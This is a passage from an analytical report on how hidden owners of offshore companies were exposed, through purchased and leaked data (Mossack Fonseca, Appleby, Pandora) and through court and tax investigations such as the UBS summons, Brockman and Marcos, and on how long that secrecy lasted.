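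The first results came in October, ten months after the purchase. n-tv's *NRW findet fast 400 Verdachtsfälle von Steuerbetrug* (2026) reports 398 suspected cases with a link to Germany, found in purchased provider data that match the December description. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Datenträger zu Steueroasen führt zu 398 Verdachtsfällen* puts 64 of them in North Rhine-Westphalia. The data comprised more than three million files, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Steueroasen und Briefkastenfirmen*, and tax offices still had to check whether anyone had evaded tax. It was therefore too early to say how much money the purchase would recover.

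The outcomes of these cases may be hard to find out. Schlüsselburg (2026), in *Entwicklungen von Steuerfahndungen aufgrund von angekauften Datenleaks II*, asked what had become of Berlin's 610 earlier cases. The city could not say how much tax it had recovered or how many people it had prosecuted, and it declined to check the files by hand because of the work involved. The federal government likewise told the Bundestag, the national parliament, that it did not know how many tax prosecutions stemmed from the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers, because the states do not report the reasons for their cases.

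### Whether a standing buyer causes more leaks

A standing buyer almost certainly raises the breach rate by making it more likely that copied files reach someone who will use them. None of the banks Falciani approached in Lebanon bought his data, but from 2010 anyone with a list of Germans at a Swiss bank knew of a government that might pay for it. If Lapour was telling the truth about why he began his collection, it might have stayed private without such a buyer.

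It is less clear whether these purchases lead more people to copy files. Otte and the UBS employee sold their data after the first purchase had made headlines, and money is a plausible motive for both. But in the early 2010s, banks were also putting more records into searchable systems, and newspapers and foreign prosecutors were paying more attention to Swiss accounts. Swiss prison sentences discouraged copying. Bethmann and Kvasnicka measured how owners responded to the purchases but did not test how bank employees responded.

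A good test of whether buyers encourage theft would use the dates on which people copied files, since publication dates partly reflect when a buyer appeared. It would compare Swiss banks that had many German customers with similar banks that had few, before and after February 2010. It would also need to include thefts that the banks discovered but where nobody bought the data, perhaps by using criminal complaints. Otherwise, buyers could seem to cause thefts that they had only brought to light.

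Records of the offers tax authorities received, including those they refused, would help too. Berlin says nobody has offered it data since the start of 2023. Sellers may go to the state known for buying. If so, North Rhine-Westphalia's long list of purchases partly reflects where sellers choose to take stolen data.

Until someone runs such a test, the rate for Swiss banks with German customers in 2010–2014 is best treated as a high-end case, because a wealthy government was then paying more than a million euros for a typical dataset and could expect to earn the money back. Data stolen from a record holder whose clients owed no tax to such a government would be worth much less to a thief.

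## How files left law firms and company agents

Courts identified Kieber, Falciani and several of the people who sold Swiss bank data to Germany, so there is a record of how they got the files, but no court has identified the source of the much larger archives that left law firms, company agents and registries from 2013 onwards. The evidence on how those archives got out comes from statements by the firms, a few remarks by anonymous sources, and inferences by outsiders who never saw the firms' internal systems.

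### Mossack Fonseca

Files left Mossack Fonseca at least three times. Sinico (2016), in *What about the hack?*, reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia bought the first, small set on a CD from an anonymous source for nearly €1 million and began investigating the firm more than a year before the Panama Papers. The seller later gave the same material to reporters, according to ICIJ's *Panama Papers source says Russia wants me dead*.

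The CD led to a raid on a German bank. In 2015, shortly after the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on the raid, a person who called himself John Doe contacted one of its reporters, Bastian Obermayer, and offered a much larger collection from the same firm. He did not ask for money, according to The Next Web's *#PanamaPapers was a hack, not a whistleblow* (2016). In an interview published in OCCRP's *Panama Papers Whistleblower Speaks Out* (2022), Doe, who is still anonymous, said he had also tried the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, whose journalists were not interested, and later wrote to WikiLeaks, which did not reply.

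The firm's co-founder, Ramón Fonseca, told Reuters, "We rule out an inside job" (Asia Times, 2016). He said the firm had a theory but didn't explain it. He also said there was evidence of a hack from Europe, but RFE/RL's *'Panama Papers' Law Firm Says It Was Hacked* reports that he declined to give details.

Outside researchers checked the systems visible from the internet and found badly outdated web software, including on the portal where clients viewed sensitive documents. WP Tavern's *Outdated and Vulnerable WordPress and Drupal Versions* called this a plausible way in, but added that investigators had not confirmed that an outsider used it.

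An academic writing on a University of Kent blog thought an insider more likely than an intruder. The data had come out gradually, which suggested someone who could see every file but could not copy them all at once. The newspaper also seemed to have a complete folder for each shell company, which intercepted emails would not have produced. The academic conceded that an intruder with the same access as a member of staff would have looked much the same, and that nobody was really sure. Doe could also have copied the files quickly and sent them to the newspaper in instalments, so their gradual arrival does not show that they were copied gradually.

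Doe's own words are weak evidence that he had inside access. In 2022 he spoke of deciding to compile "the data available to me at Mossack Fonseca". An employee or contractor might well say this, but so might an intruder, and a source who fears for his life has good reason to be vague. It remains unclear whether he was an insider.

The third loss came after the firm told clients that it had installed a firewall and begun to encrypt records of who owned what. In June 2018 reporters published stories based on another 1.2 million documents, which someone had again given to Süddeutsche Zeitung. OCCRP's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Fresh Financial Secrets* (2018) dates them from a few months before April 2016 to December 2017. They begin roughly where the first collection stops, so they could have come from the same source, who never lost access, or from a different person who copied only recent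 files.

The second leak contained names that could not have been in the first, because after the Panama Papers the firm's staff pressed intermediaries for passports and other proof of who owned its companies. In July 2017, for example, the firm learned that heirs of the jeweller Pierre Cartier controlled Panamanian companies it had set up, and reporters had this information within a year.

Doe also gave Mossack Fonseca files to the German Federal Police in 2017 for a reported €5 million, though he says the government did not honour the financial arrangement. If these were copies of files he already had, the handover did not involve a new breach of the firm.

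### Appleby

The law firm Appleby has given the most detailed account of an outside attack. In October 2017, after ICIJ sent it questions, Appleby confirmed a "data security incident" from the year before. Bernews' *Appleby* (2017) reports that shortly before the Paradise Papers were published, the firm said it believed, but did not know for certain, that criminals had stolen "a limited number of private documents" from servers in several of its offices. About half of the files in the Paradise Papers were Appleby's.

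After the stories were published, Appleby blamed an intruder who used "the tactics of a professional hacker" and covered their tracks, and said nobody who worked at the firm was responsible. Global Legal Post's *Appleby fights back after intense media coverage of data hack* reports that a forensic team had found "no definitive evidence that any data had left our systems".

Appleby's account is better evidence than Fonseca's, because Appleby had hired outside investigators and could give the year of the incident. An intrusion probably happened, and it is reasonable to infer that the intruder took the files that reached the press. But if the investigators could not show that any data had left the firm, they could not confirm that inference.

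Appleby's denial is about people who work at the firm, so it does not cover former staff of a fiduciary business (one that administers trusts and companies for clients) that Appleby no longer owns. Those staff might once have had access to the files. After Appleby settled a lawsuit over the leak, a joint statement said that the vast majority of the documents came from that business. Süddeutsche Zeitung, which also received these files, has not revealed its source, according to The Register's *Paradise Papers were not an inside job, says leaky offshore law firm*.

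### Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust

The 2013 files arrived in the mail on a hard drive. Gerard Ryle, ICIJ's director, obtained them through a three-year investigation of Firepower, an Australian corporate scandal. According to PCIJ, a Philippine investigative newsroom, they included four large databases and more than two million emails, with details of over 122,000 companies and trusts. The files came from two providers, Portcullis TrustNet in Singapore and Commonwealth Trust Limited in the British Virgin Islands.

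Portcullis's founder, David Chong, called the leak "data theft" in an interview quoted in International Finance's *Singapore Wealth Manager in 'Eye of Storm' after E-mail leak by ICIJ* (2013). The phrase could describe theft by an employee or an outsider, so it doesn't help identify the source.

There are some signs that an insider leaked the data. The Center for Public Integrity, then ICIJ's parent organisation, cited a Guardian report that a whistleblower had given the offshore data to the British tax authorities in 2009. Wikipedia's *David Chong* article attributes the leak more specifically to an independent contractor, but it is too weak a source to settle the matter.

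An employee of a Singapore firm would not normally have a Caribbean competitor's archive. A contractor for both firms might, as might an intruder or someone who collected copies from two people. The dates don't quite fit either, because ICIJ's files run to 2010. Either the whistleblower went to the authorities later than 2009 or someone kept copying files after that.

It is also uncertain whether the tax authorities and ICIJ had the same files. In May 2013 the British, American and Australian authorities announced that they had data on offshore structures in several of the places covered by ICIJ's files. *No safe havens for offshore tax cheats*, a statement by the British tax authority, HMRC, gives the size of the data as 400 gigabytes, while ICIJ had 260. An Australian official saw "very strong similarities" between the two sets but would not confirm that the records were the same, according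 to ICIJ's *Authorities announce tax haven investigation* (2013).

### The Pandora providers and the Cypriot firms

ICIJ does not comment on the source of the Pandora Papers, except to say that it did not pay for the data and that the data came without conditions. The Irish Times' *What are the Pandora Papers?* reports that one anonymous source shared the files of all 14 providers. If so, the source was probably not just an unhappy employee, since one person is unlikely to have worked for 14 competing firms in places as far apart as Panama, Cyprus and the Seychelles.

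There could have been anywhere from one to 14 breaches. The source might have broken into the firms one by one, had access to a supplier they shared, or collected copies that other people had made. Some firms had filed documents by client and others by office, some had no apparent system, and some had scanned paper files. These differences are slight evidence against a single shared database, although a storage company could have held all the files in that condition.

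The Cypriot files, which group seven separate leaks under one name, raise the same difficulty. One of ICIJ's partners was Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked and hacked data. Its involvement doesn't show how the files left the firms, because it takes material from both insiders and intruders. Many of the firms' clients were Russian, and the files run to 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so either kind of source could plausibly have had a political motive.

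The same group obtained the files of Formations House, a London company agent. According to OCCRP's *About the data*, the company's owner told journalists of a report that the data was stolen. Like Chong's complaint, this does not establish who took the data.

### Registries and abandoned files

An unknown source gave internal data from the Bahamas registry to Obermayer and his colleague Frederik Obermaier in 2016. The data from 19 government registries in the Paradise Papers also came through Süddeutsche Zeitung, but it is not known how the data left the registries.

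Some registry data may have been obtained without a breach, because many registries are at least partly open to the public. Appleby noted that the BBC said it had used "publicly available documents" as well as the firm's own. Counting the 19 registries as 19 breaches would therefore be a mistake. Most of them would not belong in a breach rate for record holders anyway, because registry entries often name no beneficial owner.

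Files can also get out without a hacker or a disloyal employee, when a firm leaves them behind. La Hougue, a trust business in Jersey, left records behind when it moved to Panama. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Jersey Offshore* (2020) reports that a woman and her husband used them to bring a fraud case against her father, John Dick, and shared digital copies with the press. Jersey lawyers had described Dick as the beneficial owner of the La Hougue entities. His own lawyers denied this, and he was contesting the case.

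### Insider, outsider or unknown

The table sorts the leaks by route and includes the two best documented bank cases for comparison.

| Leak | Category | Evidence on the route | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGT and HSBC | Insider | Kieber's admission, the Swiss case against Falciani | Strong |
| Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust (2013) | Unknown, perhaps an insider | Press report of a whistleblower | Weak |
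| Mossack Fonseca, CD sold to Germany | Unknown | None beyond an anonymous seller | None |
| Mossack Fonseca, Panama Papers (2016) | Unknown | Firm's claim of a foreign hack, outdated software, source's hint of inside access | Weak in both directions |
| Mossack Fonseca, second leak (2018) | Unknown | Dates of the files | Very weak |
| Bahamas registry (2016) and Paradise registries (2017) | Unknown | None | None |
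| Appleby (2017) | Outside intrusion | Firm's account of a forensic investigation | Moderate |
| Asiaciti (2017) | Unknown | None | None |
| Pandora providers (2021) | Unknown | Report of a single source for 14 firms | Weak, mainly against an ordinary employee |
| Cypriot firms (2023) | Unknown | None | None |
| Formations House | Unknown | Owner's reference to theft | Weak |

News reports often call a leak a hack when nobody has established how the files got out. The Next Web's headline stated as fact that the Panama Papers came from a hack, relying on Fonseca's word. His firm had an interest in that explanation, because a firm that blames a foreign hacker can present itself as the victim of a crime, while one that blames an employee has to explain to clients why that person could read their files and whether anyone else could do the same. Such statements may still be true, but they deserve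 little weight without technical details.

The Offshore Leaks, Panama, Paradise, Pandora and Cypriot files came from 25 private firms. Treating every unexplained loss as a hack would give a count of 25 hacked firms, although only Appleby has described a forensic investigation that found an intruder. Counting them all as insider cases because the bank leaks were would be no more reliable.

The proportion of insiders among identified sources could also be quite different from the proportion among all sources. Investigators learned the names of Kieber, Falciani and the UBS employee partly because these men negotiated, travelled or received money. A source who gives files to a newspaper and asks for nothing leaves less of a trail, and the newspaper will protect their identity.

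Whether an insider or an outsider took the files matters for estimating how long secrecy lasts, because the two risks depend on different things. The insider risk depends on how many people can open the files and whether they have somewhere to take them. The outsider risk depends more on the state of the firm's systems and how much strangers want the contents. A firm that halved its staff might lower the first risk without changing the second. The total breach rate can be estimated without knowing how many breaches were of each kind, and it is the safer number to use for past decades. Applying that rate to a different kind of record holder requires a judgment about whether insiders or outsiders would be likely to take the files.

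### How late the firms found out

Copying leaves the originals in place, so a firm can lose its whole archive without noticing. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* dates Mossack Fonseca's discovery of the leak to 9 March 2016, when reporters were already calling. A source had first offered the data to Süddeutsche Zeitung about a year earlier. The firm had 25 days left before publication. On the first of those days, it asked Panama's attorney general to question journalists who were filming in the country, and to keep them in their hotel until they explained how they got the documents.

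In early 2015 the press reported the German bank raid that prompted Doe to write, which stemmed from a dataset from Mossack Fonseca. The firm could have known then that someone had taken some of its files, but it discovered the larger loss only a year later. When a banker in Jersey asked which owners' details had been taken and when, an employee replied that the firm had stopped any more of its email from being taken in the hack "as of March". If that was right, someone still had access to the email system long after the reporters had begun work.

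Appleby knew about its intrusion sooner but did not know what had been taken. It sued the Guardian and the BBC, partly to learn which documents they had. ICIJ's *Paradise Papers* reports that the two agreed in a settlement to explain which documents might have underpinned their journalism. In 2018, about two years after the intrusion, Appleby's managing partner said the firm was now "well on" its way to being able to tell clients what had been stolen.

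In the 2013 case, British officials held their data for three or four years before announcing an investigation. By May 2013 they had identified about 200 advisers and more than 100 people who benefited from the structures. Ryle told the New Zealand Herald that officials once came to demand ICIJ's documents, and that it emerged a few weeks later that they "had them all along" and had not looked. The article does not make clear which leak he meant, but the story fits the 2013 files.

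A provider's clients could therefore believe their secret was safe for a year or more after the files had been copied, and the provider usually believed this too. ICIJ worked on the Pandora files for more than a year before publishing, and during that time a large group of reporters could identify the owners while the public could not. The date on which a firm announces a breach is almost useless for estimating when the files were copied, and it often falls within a few weeks of exposure.

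John Doe, the anonymous source of the Panama Papers, said in 2022 that the German Federal Police had repeatedly turned down other offshore data. The police declined to comment. If Doe was telling the truth, at least one more collection existed that nobody had used.

### Many owners, one breach

A breach at a provider does not single out individual owners, so an owner's caution made no difference to whether someone copied Mossack Fonseca's files. Most reporters were interested in the Pandora files because of the presidents and other politicians in them, but the same servers also held the records of doctors and small business owners.

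The arithmetic is simple. Let *h* be a provider's yearly breach rate. If *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one breach in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *h*)*ᵀ*

At an assumed rate of 1% a year, the chance of a leak over 20 years is about 18%. For an owner named in the files of two unconnected record holders, each with that rate, it is about 33%. In this formula, the chance depends on the record holders and how long they keep the files, not on the owner.

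Suppose a provider has 1,000 clients and a 1% chance each year of having all their files copied. On average, ten clients a year will have their files copied, the same as if each used a separate provider with the same risk. But with separate providers, between four and 16 clients would be affected in most years, whereas with one provider, none are affected in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 are affected in the other. A long period without a leak is therefore weak evidence that a provider's clients are safe.

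This limits what the leaks can show about rates. The 29,000 beneficial owners whom ICIJ identified in the Pandora Papers came from 11 providers. For rare events, the relative error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of independent events. The error is about 0.6% if all 29,000 owners are treated as independent, but about 30% if only the 11 providers are. If one person obtained all the files in a single operation, the error is about as large as the estimate itself.

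An owner who moves to another provider can still be exposed by the first one, which may keep the old files for years. Appleby still had documents from a business it had sold. At least 113 Panamanian companies left Mossack Fonseca for Alcogal between April 2016 and 2020, and 759 BVI companies considered moving to Trident Trust. Files from Alcogal and Trident Trust later leaked in the Pandora Papers, so any owner who moved to either firm had used two providers whose files leaked.

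Clients of the same provider all face the risk that someone will copy its files, but a leak does not expose every owner at the same time. The provider may never have recorded an owner's name, and reporters and tax offices choose whom to pursue.

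## Hidden owners found by investigators and courts without a leak

A government can force a bank to hand over its files even if they have never been stolen. Hidden owners are also exposed when a spouse sues, when police search a nominee's home, or when a ruler falls and the next government finds his papers. These routes differ in what it takes to start them and in how many owners they expose.

| Route | What it needs in order to start | Whom it can reach |
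|---|---|---|
| Summons for unnamed clients | A court's approval and a reason to suspect a group of clients | Members of that group who are in the bank's records |
| Settlement with a bank | Enough evidence against the bank to make it cooperate | Clients from the country that brought the case |
| Search or seizure | A suspect and, if the papers are abroad, the help of that country's police | The suspect and others named in the papers |
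| Divorce or other civil suit | Someone with a claim who believes there are hidden assets | One owner, and sometimes business partners |
| Change of government | The fall of someone who had controlled the investigators | The former ruler, relatives and associates |

### The UBS summons

A "John Doe" summons lets the IRS demand the names of everyone in a group, such as a bank's clients, whereas an ordinary tax summons concerns a taxpayer whose name the authorities already know. According to the IRS's *Special Procedures for John Doe Summonses* (2025), a federal court must first approve the summons after hearing only the government's side. The IRS has to show that it is investigating a particular person or an identifiable group, that it has a reasonable basis for believing they may have broken tax law, and that it cannot readily get the information elsewhere. A reasonable basis is a lower standard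 than probable cause, which US police need for a search warrant, but the IRS must already have found a specific tax problem and may not use the summons to look for one. If the bank's response is still unresolved after six months, the time limits for taxing and prosecuting the unnamed clients stop running until it is settled.

In the UBS case, Birkenfeld supplied much of the early evidence about how the business worked. The bank had agreed in 2000 to report the income and identities of American clients who held US securities. In *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the Justice Department alleged that UBS staff evaded this duty by helping clients open new accounts in the names of nominees or sham entities. A Florida court authorised the summons in mid-2008.

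UBS settled the criminal case in February 2009. It agreed to pay $780 million and, on an order from the Swiss financial regulator, to name some of its American clients immediately. The US government then sued for the remaining names. According to the Justice Department's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons*, up to 52,000 customers had secret accounts, with about $14.8 billion in assets in the mid-2000s.

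The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *UBS* (2009) explains that in August 2009 the United States agreed to withdraw the summons, and Switzerland agreed to process a treaty request for about 4,450 accounts within a year, roughly one in twelve of the 52,000 in the lawsuit. The Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* says the United States would still receive substantially all the accounts it had been interested in. The selection criteria covered accounts that clients held through offshore companies, so putting an account in a company's name did not keep its owner off the list.

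The Justice Department announced that by late 2009 over 14,700 taxpayers had come forward to report foreign accounts to the IRS. That was more than three times the number of accounts in the treaty request, though not all of these taxpayers banked with UBS. As with the German data purchases, the threat of being named seems to have led many people who were not on the list to come forward.

### The Swiss Bank Program

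In August 2013 the Justice Department offered other Swiss banks a way to avoid prosecution. A bank with reason to believe it had committed tax offences had until the end of the year to come forward. It then had to describe its cross-border business, give details of each American-owned account, help with treaty requests for more information, and pay a penalty. The Justice Department signed agreements with 80 such banks between March 2015 and January 2016 and collected more than $1.36 billion. Banks already under criminal investigation could not join. Johannesen and Stolper count 16 Swiss banks that the United States investigated separately, with settlements totalling more than $4 billion.

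The banks also had to report where money went when a client closed a secret account, and which banks had sent money into such accounts. This let investigators follow clients who had left UBS. One of the 80 banks, Hyposwiss (later HSZH), had taken 83 accounts through two groups of clients who came mainly from UBS. In August 2008, when the UBS investigation was already public, Hyposwiss's general counsel asked in an email, "Why should we freely throw away a good business opportunity?" The Justice Department published the email when Hyposwiss settled in January 2016. Clients who moved from UBS to Hyposwiss gained at most a few more years of secrecy.

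The programme also put pressure on owners directly. Banks could reduce their penalties by persuading American clients to disclose their accounts voluntarily. From August 2014, a client who waited until the authorities had publicly identified the bank paid a penalty of 50% of the account's highest value, instead of 27.5%. By January 2016, more than 54,000 taxpayers had come forward and paid over $8 billion in tax, interest and penalties. That total includes people who responded to the UBS case and probably some who feared a leak, so it does not measure the effect of the programme alone.

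Some banks did not report all their US-related accounts, even though they risked prosecution for leaving any out. The Justice Department later obtained another $14 million from the bank UBP, whose list of such accounts had grown by 97. The department also announced that it had collected $1.2 million from Banque Bonhôte, in Neuchâtel, for accounts the bank had not disclosed. The case of Robert Smith, one of Bonhôte's American clients, led investigators towards a much larger case.

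### Robert Brockman's trusts

Robert Brockman was the chief executive of a Texas company that sold software to car dealers. His indictment, *United States of America v. Robert T. Brockman* (2020), alleges that he hid about $2 billion in investment gains from the IRS. He denied it. On paper, most of the company belonged to a Bermuda trust set up in May 1981, whose beneficiaries were Brockman, his wife, his brother and his sister-in-law. Prosecutors alleged that the conspiracy began in December 1999, a few months before he committed $300 million through an offshore company to the first fund of Vista Equity Partners, a new private equity firm. They also alleged that the trustees and directors were his employees and that he made every important decision.

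Smith, Vista's founder, admitted in a signed Justice Department statement, *Exhibit A to Robert F. Smith Non-Prosecution Agreement Statement of Facts*, that from 2000 he had used a trust in Belize and a company in Nevis to hide his own share of the profits. A relative of his wife appeared as the trust's founder, and nominees in both places followed his instructions. Bonhôte's records nevertheless listed him as the beneficial owner of the company's Swiss account.

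The government seems to have become interested in Smith because of his divorce. His wife filed in 2013 and asserted that he had substantial foreign holdings. *How Billionaire Robert Smith Avoided Indictment In A Multimillion-Dollar Tax Case*, in Financial Advisor, reports that two unnamed people told Bloomberg News this attracted the authorities' attention. Bonhôte wrote to Smith about the Swiss Bank Program in November 2013 and again in January 2014. Smith asked to make a voluntary disclosure in March, and the IRS refused in April, as it typically does when it already knows about the assets. The divorce is the more likely source of what the IRS knew, because Bonhôte did not sign its own agreement until November 2015, but the IRS has not confirmed this.

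Brockman had called, worried about "what effect a nasty divorce might have on us", according to a 2011 email between two people who worked on his offshore entities.

A grand jury in San Francisco began investigating in 2016. In August 2018 federal agents searched the home of the Texas lawyer who had set up structures for both men. The next month police in Bermuda searched the home and storage unit of Evatt Tamine, the lawyer who managed Brockman's offshore entities. Court records listed in OffshoreAlert's *Evatt Tamine* show that the police were acting on a formal request from the Justice Department. Tamine, whom prosecutors did not charge, became a cooperating witness. He had used the encrypted email system described in the indictment, in which Brockman and his nominees used code names.

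The public learned of the allegations in October 2020, almost 21 years after the alleged concealment began and about seven years after Smith's divorce filing. Counting from the trust's creation in 1981 would give 39 years. That is too long for a main estimate, because the indictment does not allege that Brockman was evading tax in 1981 and, according to Smith, Brockman said his own father had created the trust.

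A judge ruled Brockman fit to stand trial despite his lawyers' claim that he had dementia, but he died in August 2022, before a jury could decide who owned the money. The IRS pursued his estate, which agreed in December 2025 to pay $456 million in tax and $294 million in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Estate Settles Tax Fraud Case for $750 Million* (2025). A settlement is weaker proof of ownership than a verdict, but an estate confident that the trust was independent would be unlikely to pay so much.

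Even with seized files and a cooperating nominee, prosecutors wrongly alleged that Brockman had used Tamine's consultancy to buy his own company's debt. The Royal Gazette's *Lawyer who was meant to be key witness* reports that a government lawyer later admitted that the consultancy had not bought any. Prosecutors had misunderstood some bank documents that had its name on them.

### The Marcos accounts in Switzerland

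Ferdinand Marcos became president of the Philippines in 1965. In March 1968 he and his wife, Imelda, opened accounts at Credit Suisse in Zurich under the names William Saunders and Jane Ryan. Foundations, several of them in Liechtenstein, later held the money.

The San Jose Mercury News drew attention to the family's wealth in June 1985 by reporting on property that Marcos and his associates had bought in the United States. Philippine investigators could do little while Marcos was in power. He fled to Hawaii in February 1986, and papers he left in the presidential palace contained details of the Swiss accounts. The new president, Corazon Aquino, set up a commission to recover the money. Switzerland froze the accounts that March, before receiving a formal request for legal assistance.

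Ownership therefore stayed hidden for about 18 years, and the freeze came within weeks of the change of government. Proving the case took another 17 years. In December 1991, the Philippine government asked a court to confiscate the money. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court allowed its transfer to an escrow account in December 1997, and the Philippine Supreme Court ordered the forfeiture of about $658 million in July 2003. The Philippine judges compared the deposits with the couple's lawful income of about $304,000 during the presidency. They also relied on the family's court filings and a settlement it had negotiated with the government, which treated the money as the family's.

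The bank had the records throughout those 18 years, but until 1986 the owner controlled the government with the strongest reason to ask for them.

### Investigations compared with leaks

Brockman and Marcos came to light because of conflicts around particular people, whereas a leak can expose owners nobody suspected. The UBS summons falls in between, because the IRS had to suspect the bank and a class of its customers, but not any individual client. The IRS obtained only American names, so the summons did not affect a German with an account at the same bank.

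Once investigators have found a hidden owner, they can question witnesses under threat of prosecution, which reporters cannot do. A leaked file may contain a nominee's signature without showing who told the nominee to sign, whereas Smith and Tamine could explain who gave the orders. Court cases are therefore better evidence of control than leaks are, but worse evidence of how many owners there are. They also overrepresent the very rich, people with American ties and people who have fallen out with someone who knows their finances.

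No published study appears to count how many hidden owners were exposed by each route. The official totals count different things, such as banks, accounts and taxpayers, and generally do not record what first alerted the authorities, so the share of exposures that came from leaks is unknown. Still, legal pressure was clearly a major route in Switzerland. The United States reached settlements with 96 Swiss banks in under a decade, several times the number that the press had named as losing client data. An estimate based only on the risk of a leak would overstate how long American clients of those banks stayed hidden.

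### Classifying cases that began with a leak

Many cases that look like ordinary police work began with a leak. The public first heard of Klaus Zumwinkel's case through a police raid, but it counts as a leak case because it started from Kieber's data. The raid on a German bank that followed the sale of the first Mossack Fonseca files also counts as a leak case.

The simplest rule is to classify each owner by the event that first let an authority or reporter identify them, and to record separately how investigators proved ownership and when the public found out. Smith's case then falls under divorce, with low confidence because the evidence comes from unnamed people. Brockman's falls under the investigation of an associate. Marcos's falls under a change of government rather than a leak, because officials of the new government took his own papers from the palace.

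Some owners are hard to classify because a leak contributed to their exposure without identifying them. If a leak leads a government to summon a bank's records, and those records name a client who was not in the leaked files, the client should count as identified by the summons, with a note that a leak contributed. If a taxpayer confesses after news of a data purchase, the confession should count as a voluntary disclosure prompted by a leak, unless the purchased data had already identified them.

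Tax authorities often keep the origin of a case secret, so some entries will have to stay "unknown". An analyst can calculate the results twice, first counting all the unknown cases as leak-based and then counting none of them, to see how much they affect the answer.

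## Measuring how long ownership stayed hidden

The cases so far include Marcos, whose ownership stayed hidden for about 18 years, and Brockman, whose ownership stayed hidden for almost 21 years. Both figures depend on which events mark the start and end of the period. If Marcos's period ended when the Philippine Supreme Court ordered the forfeiture of his money, rather than when Switzerland froze it, his figure would be 35 years. An analyst can compare cases only after applying the same rule for start and end dates to all of them.

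### When the clock starts and stops

Researchers can measure hidden ownership from when the provider incorporates the company, when the owner buys it, or when an asset goes into it. These dates can be years apart, and some companies never receive an asset. In November 2006, Mossack Fonseca created a BVI company called Dooley Securities. Ólöf Nordal, who later became Iceland's interior minister, and her husband had power of attorney over it. According to ICIJ, her husband said that he had meant it to hold the proceeds of share options but never transferred any money to it, and that neither of them had owned its shares. If so, measuring from incorporation would count years of hidden ownership when there was none.

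Hidden ownership can be counted as ending when someone copies the record holder's files, when an authority receives them, when the public learns who the owner is, or when the owner loses the asset. Copying the files only makes exposure possible. In the LGT case, the files were copied five to six years before the public raid on Zumwinkel. The owner may lose the asset decades after exposure or never, so the date of loss reflects law enforcement more than secrecy.

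The dates for Wintris, another BVI company, are unusually well documented. Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, who became Iceland's prime minister in 2013, and his wife, Anna Sigurlaug Pálsdóttir, bought it from Mossack Fonseca in December 2007 through the Luxembourg branch of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank. They used it to invest millions of dollars of her family's money. On the last day of 2009, he sold her his half for one dollar.

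Several record holders knew about the couple's ownership before the public did. ICIJ's *Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson* reports that in April 2013 Mossack Fonseca noted that Pálsdóttir was a politically exposed person, meaning someone whose public position or family ties call for extra checks. Iceland's tax investigators received an offer of tax-haven data in 2014, and the budget for buying it dates from 2015, according to the Government of Iceland's *Iceland's participation in international actions to prevent tax evasion* (2016). Iceland Monitor's *German Federal Bureau of Investigation passes information on former PM* (2017) reports that the data cost 37 million krona and included information about Wintris. Pálsdóttir disclosed the company on Facebook on 15 March 2016, four days after reporters asked her husband about it on camera.

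The public therefore learned of the couple's ownership after eight years and three months. If we count only until the tax investigators bought the data, the ownership stayed hidden for between seven and eight years. But Gunnlaugsson's spokesman said the couple had declared all their assets in their Icelandic tax returns since 2008. If that is correct, the tax office knew who owned Wintris almost from the beginning and learned little about its ownership from the data it bought in 2015.

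Ownership should still count as hidden when a company's name becomes public but its owner's does not. In November 2009 Landsbanki's winding-up board listed Wintris as a creditor claiming 174 million krona, but the list did not show who owned the company. Disclosures made after the owner is known should not change the date when hidden ownership is counted as ending. In 2017, a year after his wife's announcement, German federal police sent the Icelandic tax authorities more information about Gunnlaugsson from the Panama Papers.

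For most purposes, the best start date for hidden ownership is the date the owner acquired the company or put an asset into it. If neither is available, the incorporation date is a fallback. The best end date is the date of exposure, recorded separately for the tax office and the public because the two may differ by seven years or more in a case like Wintris.

### What the dates in the database mean

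An entry in ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database may include two dates besides those of incorporation and striking off. The inactivation date is when a client told the agent to deactivate the entity, and the dormancy date is when the entity stopped being active. ICIJ warns that a client can revive an inactivated or struck-off entity.

These dates rarely record a formal closure. Mossack Fonseca's client database had no closing date, so *Explore the Panama Papers Key Figures* counted a company as active from its incorporation until its inactivation or struck-off date, whichever came first. In one set of 20 entities that ICIJ lists under a single intermediary, 13 had defaulted, which may mean only that nobody had paid a fee, and just one had been formally dissolved. Three were active, two were "in transition", and one had moved to another agent, so the leaked files could not show how long that last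 entity existed.

An "active" entry is only as recent as the leaked files, which may be about three years old by the time of publication. The copying cannot have finished before the date of the last record. When the source of a leak is unknown, that date may be the only evidence of when the files were copied.

After a company closes, its owner stays hidden until someone outside the provider reads the files that name them. The asset may also have gone to another company. For instance, Mossack Fonseca created Falson & Co. in the Seychelles in 2005. Bjarni Benediktsson, Iceland's finance minister when the Panama Papers came out, owned a third of it. The registry removed Falson in 2012, but ICIJ did not report his connection to it until 2016.

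Benediktsson said he had declared his ownership to the tax authorities and that his part in the investment, four flats in Dubai, had been public for years. The Icelandic newspaper DV had reported on the Dubai property in 2010. The public learned of the investment about five years after the company was created, and of the company itself after about 11. An analyst who treated the company's removal from the register as the end of secrecy would get seven years, which is wrong for both the investment and the company.

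### How long offshore companies last

ICIJ's *The growth* says that Mossack Fonseca's companies were normally active for only a short time, but gives no average. It also reports that the number of active companies peaked at almost 82,000 in 2009. *Expropriations, Property Confiscations and New Offshore Entities* (Bayer, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) counts incorporations in the same files, excluding 816 entities with no incorporation date and 246 with links to politicians or officials. Incorporations were highest in 2005–2007, at about 12,000 a year.

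When the number of active companies is stable, it equals the number of new companies each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. Dividing 82,000 active companies by 12,000 new ones a year gives an average lifetime of roughly seven years.

The true average may be longer, because incorporations were below 12,000 in most years, so the number of active companies had not reached the level the peak rate would eventually produce. It may also be shorter, because a company that moved to another provider could still appear active in Mossack Fonseca's files if nobody entered an end date. Most companies could also have lasted well under seven years if a few lasted for decades, which would fit ICIJ's description.

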